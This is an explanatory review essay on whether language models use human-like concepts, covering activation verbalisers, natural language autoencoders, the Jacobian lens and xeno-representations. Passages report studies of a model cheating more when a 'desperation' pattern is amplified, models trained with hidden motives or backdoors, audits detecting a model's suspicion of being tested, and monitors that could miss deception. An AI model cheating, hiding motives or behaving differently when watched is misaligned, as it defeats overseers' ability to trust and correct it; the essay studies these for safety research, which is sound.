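The odd-one-out studies may overstate the match between human and machine categories because they test only things that people already name and separate from their surroundings. Their 1,854 objects come from THINGS, a database that researchers built around words for concrete objects. A category that cuts across objects, such as a certain kind of edge or a relation between foreground and background, is therefore unlikely to show up.

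The method narrows the comparison further because a property affects the result only if it changes which object is the odd one out. A network could therefore use a property constantly in its computations without that property appearing among the dimensions. The dimensions for VGG-16 accounted for 84% of the variance in its similarities, and an important property can lie in the remaining 16%. The researchers also required non-negative and mostly small values, partly because these make dimensions easier to interpret. A fairer test would include images that people find hard to name, or images chosen because the network treats them as very similar and people don't.

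These limits don't undermine the differences the studies found. If people and an image network weigh meaning and appearance differently even on objects that people chose, a broader collection is unlikely to reduce the difference.

### Shared concepts and learnable ones

People might still be able to learn the categories they don't share with neural networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalise. They accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people, and their conjecture doesn't require networks to use concepts that people already have.

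A concept such as "dog" is shared if a network has it as well as people. Other concepts are learnable, meaning that people can come to understand them, as they did with the ordering of numbers by exponent that they used to understand the network that multiplies modulo 113. Odd-one-out tests measure whether concepts are shared, whereas the study that taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters tested whether people could learn them. A network's answers could differ from people's on every odd-one-out question without refuting Explanatory Optimism, because people might still be able to learn the network's concepts.

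Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A network can generalise only if it has picked up regularities, and a regularity allows a shorter description. A pendulum's position over time, for instance, reduces to one equation and a starting point. They also require explanations to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

But a shorter description may still be too long for a person to read. Compressing a network of 100 billion parameters by a factor of 10,000 would still leave 10 million numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that compression alone doesn't make something easier to understand, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no clearer. They also acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of rough rules.

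They argue that mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the causal steps inside a network, can't succeed unless the principle is true. That gives researchers a reason to hope it is true, but it isn't evidence. The best evidence comes from small networks, such as those that do modular arithmetic, and it supports a more modest principle, that people can understand some of the algorithms networks learn. This is enough for a researcher trying to explain one behaviour, but not to be sure that nothing in a large model has been missed.

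## Translating activations into ordinary language, 2024 to 2026

If language models learned most of their categories from human text, they may be able to describe their own activations in words. Free-text descriptions could also convey more than short labels such as "dog", which researchers score by how well the labels predict activations, because a paragraph can include mixtures and exceptions that a label leaves out.

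Pan and colleagues introduced an early version of this idea, LatentQA, in 2024. Barez and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning a language model to be an "activation verbaliser". Researchers give a model an instruction, such as to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and record its activations during the conversation. They then train a second model to answer questions about those activations. They can work out the right answers because they know the instruction.

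This training covers only properties that researchers can already state and ask about, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained similar models on Pan's data for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% either way. For a query about bypassing electronic locks, one model invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

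### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also developed a method that needs no questions, the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains it as a round trip through three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, which stays fixed, reads a text. The researchers record one layer's activations at one token, h, and rescale them to length 1.
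2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own version of the activations, ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring ĥ closer to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to read them better.

The score is the share of the variance that survives the trip:

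score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the round trip gives an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7, which means the text has lost 30% of the variance.

This objective does not require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the scores went up. The researchers therefore trained both copies on readable summaries first. To write these summaries, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Its prompt suggested kinds of features to consider, including syntax, genre, style and the direction of a story.

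Nobody chooses a label for each unit, but a human idea of what a description should contain is built in before the main training begins. The researchers concede that this introduces unknown biases, and the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted to the end of training. The garbled runs suggest that the objective alone does not produce readable English.

Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries alone. Further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the autoencoders the team evaluated, which covered Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew roughly what the activations should contain, though some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one test.

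### Acting on the descriptions

Researchers can test a description by editing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentions rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time.

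Adding "mouse" to a description might just make the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told the model to give an odd number but also revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the behaviour was fragile and the team could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

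Researchers have also used descriptions to find facts they could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the team suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it.

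The results of that test depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer included many of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them. If a description leaves something out, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### What a good score proves

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose the verbaliser writes "ships" whenever the target model reads a recipe, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "ships" into the activations for recipes. The reconstructor would then recover the activations perfectly from a false description. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a person's account of their own reasons, which can be fluent but fail to describe the process that produced the decision.

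Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to a few sentences lowered the scores a lot, but also removed information. The results are evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. They are weaker evidence against the recipe case, because the French translation of "ships" still means ships, and the reconstructor could still decode it as "recipe".

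The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as scores improved.

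*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* gives more direct evidence that a description can score well on reconstruction without being true. Its author found that most of the names in one autoencoder's descriptions were false, and added a reward for names that occur in the text. The post reports that the descriptions became more truthful and kept the information needed for reconstruction. If true and false descriptions can both carry that information, we can't use reconstruction alone to decide which to believe. The experiment used one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, and the reward checked only exact matches.

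A reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbaliser would be a better test of the verbaliser's descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares such a reconstructor with the usual one. If the verbaliser used "ships" to describe a recipe, a reconstructor that took the word at face value would fail, however well the original pair performed. The paper also evaluates each claim in a description separately, since a description can be right about a passage's subject and wrong about everything else.

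Even a true description may only restate the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with twelve models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. Verbalisers trained on the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The text never contained the word, so they could not have copied it, but they might have guessed it from traces of the hints. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a verbaliser, being a capable language model, could infer things that the target model had not.

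### What a low score proves

Most of the evidence so far suggests that the missing 20% to 40% of the variance is due to the translator's limits rather than to content that language can't express. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, further training of the translator raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 while the target model stayed the same, so at least a third of the variance was translatable even though the earlier translator had missed it.

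Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. At that rate, a score that went from 0.6 after 1,000 steps to 0.7 after 10,000 would reach 1 after 10 million. A score that levelled off well below 1 would be more suggestive, but the limit could still come from the length of the description or the skill of the two models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores of the three Claude models but did best on four of the five tests of informativeness, so the score is a poor way to compare how well different models translate.

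Some content may resist translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. But a person who found the trigger might describe it easily, so this example doesn't show that models have content with no human equivalent.

### Words that a model is ready to say

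*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, approaches translation from the model's output. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words that the model produces now or later. For each layer, the researchers average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

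Here h is the layer's activation at one position, and h_final is the last layer's activation at that position or a later one. Multiplying h by J, then by the table the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the translation.

Averaging across texts matters because a direction might raise the chance of "spider" in only one peculiar sentence. A direction that raises it across many texts is a better candidate for a general readiness to produce the word. The word need not appear in the output. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the model's processing, and replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6.

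The researchers use the term J-space for the activity they can build from a few of these word directions. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Yet they strongly affect what the model can report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

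The model also uses the other nine tenths of the activity. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
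| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Removing the strongest J-space contents altogether divided the tasks in a similar way. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage, but its accuracy fell to near zero on questions that required several unwritten reasoning steps.

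The remaining activity can include categories that people have, such as Claude's count of the characters in a line. When the model only has to decide where to break the line, no number words appear in the lens. When someone asks for the count, number words do appear, and changing them changes the answer from 46 to 65 but doesn't move the line break. The model can use a familiar quantity without putting it in a form connected to words. Most sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space seem to involve grammar and similar bookkeeping.

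### A dictionary as a checklist

Like Network Dissection, the Jacobian lens can find only concepts on a fixed list, though its list is much longer because it includes every token in the model's vocabulary. It can show "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, only as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to phrases by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate. The longer list is still limited to concepts that have been put into words.

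The researchers observe that Claude's workspace is made almost entirely of words, whereas people also think in images and planned movements. But their method looks for word directions, so it could hardly have found anything else. They accept that their account may be incomplete, and some of their evidence suggests that it is. Later parts of the network amplify word directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. The method did not guarantee this result, which supports the idea that word directions are special. But in some layers, certain sparse autoencoder directions are amplified even more, so single words may approximate whatever the model is using.

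The failed interventions are consistent with this. In 192 attempts to replace one country, month, animal or number with another, the answer changed as intended 76 times, or 101 times with a stronger swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, and swaps between number words were the least successful. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

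Some readings also make no sense to the researchers. These could be noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that nobody has recognised, and the researchers can't tell which from the lens. Pierucci and colleagues still see the J-space as a concrete way to ask how much of a model's organisation can be put into words.

### Emotions chosen from a list

Anthropic's 2026 study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* started with a set of words, whereas the methods above produced words as output. According to *The Anthropic Problem*, a critical essay written from a psychologist's perspective, the researchers compiled 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each one. They recorded the activations that went with each emotion, then looked for the same patterns in Claude's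 own conversations.

Researchers found activation patterns for concepts such as "desperation" in the model, and interventions showed that these patterns affect its behaviour. Strengthening the "desperation" pattern made the model cheat more, and weakening it made the model cheat less. The pattern also became active as the model kept failing at an impossible programming task.

The essay accepts these data but rejects the labels. It argues that researchers who calibrate an instrument to human emotions and apply it to a system trained on human text will find human emotions, or at least the nearest match to whatever is there, and so will miss the model's own states. It favours observing behaviour first and letting the categories emerge from those observations.

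This is a strong objection to treating the list as an inventory, because a search for 171 human emotions can't show that Claude has 171 such states, or that it has no others. The objection is much weaker against the interventions. Choosing the word "desperation" in advance did not ensure that the pattern would affect cheating, and there would be no particular reason to expect that effect from a direction that merely reflected the researchers' vocabulary.

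The interventions still don't establish whether "desperation" is the right name for the pattern. The essay proposes that the pattern is a learned avoidance of failure, because training penalises failure, and calls it closer to a trauma response. Trauma is also a human category, and arguably a more loaded one. The two readings can be tested against each other. The researchers obtained the pattern from stories about desperate characters, where Claude itself was not failing at anything, which is evidence that the pattern doesn't track only the model's own failures. If the pattern were equally strong before the training that penalises failure, the essay's explanation would be even less plausible. If it appeared only after that training, or responded far more to failed tasks than to desperate people, "desperation" would look like a poor translation.

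Neither result would show that Claude feels desperate, and inferring this from the label would be an anthropomorphic error.

### Use in audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, partly to look for unspoken suspicions of being tested. Anthropic reports that on a standard coding test, the autoencoders' descriptions of activations suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this measure tended to fall when they made test questions more realistic, as it should if it tracks suspicion. But nobody can check the percentages against what the model believes, so the researchers advise using the percentages only to compare tests or conditions.

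The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. The Jacobian lens needs much less computation, and the J-space researchers suggest using it to flag transcripts for people to review.

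Translation can be useful for this kind of screening without being accurate in detail. If a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 conversations, and 30 of those involve real deception, people can check the 100 by other means. The 9,900 it passed over are harder to check. The J-space researchers warn that a harmful habit might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, or might depend on a concept with no one-token name. In either case the monitor could miss the model's misbehaviour.

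## Identifying a representation before naming it, 2026

Every translation method has to put what it finds into words. Pierucci and colleagues propose studying a representation first and looking for words afterwards. Theirs is the fullest statement of the view that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek for "stranger", and define three sets:

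M = all the distinctions that a model represents and uses

H = the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts

X = M \ H, the rest of M

Kim's overlapping sets also allowed for knowledge that only people have, whereas this H lies entirely within M because it describes a single model. X is also narrower than the set of things people find surprising. A mermaid is fictional but easy to understand as part woman and part fish, so a model's representation of mermaids would belong to H. A representation of a distinction that people understand but have no word for would also belong to H. For example, Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can see the difference without having such words.

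The border of H depends on the word "adequately", which is hard to define precisely. One of the paper's invented xeno-representations, the "echoid", makes tokens far apart in a text more likely to share a spelling feature. Pierucci and colleagues say that people could describe this regularity completely, which would seem to put it in H. The border may also move as people learn, so X includes distinctions that people might later understand. This makes X broader than what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which are machine concepts that nobody could effectively translate into human terms. Finding a member of X would therefore not refute Explanatory Optimism.

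### Where researchers have looked

Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep finding representations of things they already had names for, such as refusal, sentiment and truth, when a network could organise information in an enormous number of ways. Either most of the representations in models are familiar ones, or the methods researchers use mostly detect those. The question resembles one that the physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked: why has nobody seen any sign of life elsewhere in the galaxy, if it could arise in so many places?

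Pierucci and colleagues are suspicious of probes, checklists and contrasts between sets of texts because these methods all start from human categories. Even a search that starts without labels often ends by adding them. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), for instance, groups tokens by their activations, then prompts a language model to label each group in two to six words, with the instruction "Do not label it merely as an unknown concept." A group with nothing nameable in common will probably get a name anyway. The harm is limited because the paper withholds these names from some of its classifiers, but anyone who read only the names would see a familiar concept in every group.

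How much this bias matters depends on what share of a model's unfamiliar features a method finds, which nobody knows. Suppose a method finds 95% of the familiar features and reports 950 of them, along with ten real features that nobody can name. If it finds half of the unfamiliar features, the model has about 1,000 familiar features and 20 unfamiliar ones. If it finds only 1% of the unfamiliar features, the model has about 1,000 of each. The argument from search bias therefore removes a reason to think that unfamiliar features are few, but gives no reason to think that they are many.

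The published record also contains more unexplained activity than the comparison with Fermi suggests. Most of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, for example, predicted the neurons' activations poorly. But nobody has shown that any of this activity is a single representation for which people lack a concept, rather than noise or a mixture of familiar features.

A search that starts from the model has its own assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are directions and that few are active at once. Some popular designs are also based on the assumption that weak activations are rarely important. A feature that didn't fit these assumptions could be missed whether or not people had a name for it.

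### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. Let Z be the set of all possible states of a layer, where a state is a list of activations. A property is any subset of Z. The states in which the model is representing Paris form a property, and so does any arbitrary selection of states. A description is a finite string of symbols in ordinary language, mathematics or code.

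We can number all the finite strings, starting with the shortest, so we can also number the properties they describe. But if Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list can include all its subsets. If we number an endless series of different states in Z, we can define a property that includes state 1 exactly when the first property on the list excludes it, state 2 exactly when the second excludes it, and so on. This property differs from every property on the list, so it has no finite description.

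Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite, and we could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the description may be too long to be practical. Ten on-off units have 2^10 = 1,024 states. A property can include or exclude each state, so there are 2^1024 properties, or about 1.8 × 10^308. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are only about 10^200 descriptions of up to 100 symbols, so fewer than one property in 10^108 can be described that briefly. A list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state, would still describe any property of ten units in full. For 300 units, the list would need about 2 × 10^90 answers, too many for anyone to write.

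The mathematics is correct but provides little information about trained networks. Ten light switches also have 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, but this doesn't mean that they represent something beyond human understanding. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary, such as a random selection of 512 of the states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and treat which properties a model represents as an empirical question.

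The argument also concerns a different gap from the one between M and H. Its descriptions include mathematics and code, so "states in which unit 3 of layer 12 exceeds 0.5" describes a property exactly, even if nobody knows what the unit represents. A stated procedure for locating a property is itself a finite description of it, so no experiment could single out a property that has no finite description. The members of X, if there are any, would be distinctions that an experiment could single out but people couldn't interpret.

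### Which representation, and what it means

The more useful part of the proposal separates designation from interpretation. Researchers designate a representation by giving its coordinates, an identifier or the procedure that locates it, so that others know which one is under study. They interpret it by stating in human concepts what distinction it encodes. Biologists already work this way with animal communication. They have found structure in the rhythm and tempo of sperm whales' calls, though much of what the calls do is still unknown.

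It can be wise to withhold a familiar name even when it seems to fit. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a model's activations carry information about whether a sentence is coherent before the model classifies it. The paper says that the experiment doesn't justify calling what the model represents "impossibility". Whether the pattern should be called a concept at all depends on whether it extends to new systems of rules, holds across domains and models, and plays a causal part in the model's judgements.

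In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object more generally to matching parts of a network with everyday psychological categories such as belief, desire and intention. They consider these methods too fragile and would ground interpretation in behaviour instead. Pierucci and colleagues also use behavioural evidence, but combine it with evidence about the model's internal structure.

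### One candidate from start to finish

Pierucci and colleagues describe only hypothetical xeno-representations. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a dialogue, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. In each case, something later revises an expectation, but the model might group them by a more exact relation. Suppose researchers find this feature as a direction in a language model and call it D17.

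They first check that D17 recurs. Five sparse autoencoders with different random starting points learn nearly the same direction, and it responds in the same way to new collections of dialogue, law and code. Without this check, they could not tell whether D17 was an artefact of a single training run.

The researchers then intervene on D17. In exploratory tests, raising it makes the model more likely to return to something from the opening of a text. Any large disturbance might change what a model writes, so they also push the activations by the same amount in random directions, using the same texts. When they lower D17, they set it to its typical value in plain descriptions. Setting it to zero would be harder to justify, because zero doesn't necessarily mean that a representation is absent.

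| Change to the activations | Answers that return to the opening |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| D17 raised | 38% |
| D17 lowered | 9% |
| Random direction, same size of push | 21% |

Inputs that look meaningful are not enough to identify a representation. Most of the autoencoder features Menon and colleagues studied had no causal effect on the model's computation.

The result could still be luck. If the researchers tried 200 directions and 50 outcomes, they made 10,000 comparisons, and about ten of these would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance. They therefore fix the direction, the size of the push and the outcome in advance, and repeat the test on 100 new texts. This time 34 answers return to the opening. Pierucci and colleagues suggest measuring such evidence with a Bayes factor:

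BF = P(data | D17 has its own effect) / P(data | any disturbance would do this)

In a simplified version of the comparison, the first hypothesis predicts a rate of 38% and the second predicts 21%. The Bayes factor is then (0.38/0.21)³⁴ × (0.62/0.79)⁶⁶, or about 65, so the new results are about 65 times as probable if D17 has its own effect as they are under the second hypothesis.

Even interventions on fresh data can mislead if researchers read the activations in a very complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some function will match any algorithm to any network that performs the same task. They also ran tests with sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. They trained a flexible function to locate the model's supposed record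 of the names' order, then swapped this record between sentences. The outputs changed as the algorithm predicted in 100% of tests, even for language models with random parameters, which can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues ran these tests on examples held out from the function's training data, so fresh data alone did not expose the problem. When they allowed only linear functions, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. D17 is fairly safe from this objection because it is one fixed direction. But Pierucci and colleagues also imagine structures spread over many layers that no single direction captures, and researchers searching for those would need strict limits on how they read the activations.

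The next task is to describe D17's geometry: how many dimensions it has, which representations lie near it, and which changes to the input do not affect it. The researchers can use circles and other known structures as templates. They might find that D17's effect grows steadily with the size of the push, that its value stays the same when the input is translated into French, and that its nearest neighbours are directions for words such as "however". They could also look for D17 in other models, although two models can share a distinction that people cannot interpret.

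The researchers look for a name only at this stage. "Surprise" predicts D17's values on new texts poorly, with a correlation of 0.3. "A later part changes how an earlier part should be read" does better, at 0.6, and correctly predicts high values for the punchlines of jokes, which nobody had tested. It still leaves 64% of the variance unexplained. D17 is stable and has a clear effect, but its best label fits only partly, so by the standards of Pierucci and colleagues it is a candidate for X.

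D17 may instead mix two familiar features, perhaps one for exceptions and one for references to earlier text. The researchers could test this by looking for two directions that divide D17's inputs and effects between them. Or the labeller may have missed a good description, as researchers first did with the network that multiplies modulo 113. Failed labels can't prove that no human concept fits, because the next label might succeed. So even if the procedure shows that D17 affects the model's output, it can't establish that D17 belongs to X.

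Under Harding's conditions, D17 counts as a representation only if it can be wrong, which is hard to test when nobody can say what it tracks. Its effects on the model's answers can help with this test. Suppose the model overlooks an exception in a contract while D17 is low, and raising D17 corrects the answer. The low value then looks like an error, which gives some evidence of what D17 should respond to, even without a name for it.

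### Features that are active too often

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues followed a similar order with real features in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Sparse autoencoders are meant to learn rarely active features, but some features are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These "dense" features are hard to label from their inputs, and it was unclear whether they were artefacts.

The researchers removed the directions of the dense features from one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. A new autoencoder trained on the remaining activations learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned many more dense features. The dense features must therefore reflect something in the model's activations. They also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes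 a single line.

The features were named last, and many of the names were ordinary. Some features track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others make next tokens that begin with a particular letter more likely. One group was hard to interpret from the inputs that activated it or the tokens it promoted. But removing some of these features changed how widely the model spread its predictions over possible next tokens, much more than removing randomly chosen features did. They seem to help regulate the model's confidence, a familiar idea that was not apparent from the list of inputs.

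Another group comes closer to what Pierucci and colleagues are looking for. One pair of features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. For several such pairs, pushing the activations towards one feature reliably moved the model's writing towards the idea that went with that feature in the same text. A language model judged which feature each piece of writing matched. For the pairs with the strongest effects, it labelled the match "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared the writing with examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

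These features have a stable effect within a text, but no fixed label fits them. Sun and colleagues suggest that each pair may mark which of a text's topics is current, much as the word "it" refers to different things in different sentences. People can easily follow this explanation, but the researchers can't rule out an abstract property that nobody has recognised. They explained fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures.

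### Risks that nobody has defined

Safety tests look for deception, power seeking, sycophancy and other risks that people have defined in advance. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour may also depend on distinctions outside these categories, which such tests could miss. Barez and colleagues also warn that if researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. The safety argument holds even if humans have a name for everything in a model, because a familiar distinction that nobody thought to test for could cause the same trouble. Researchers who expect to find such names therefore still have a reason to look for influential structures before deciding what they mean.
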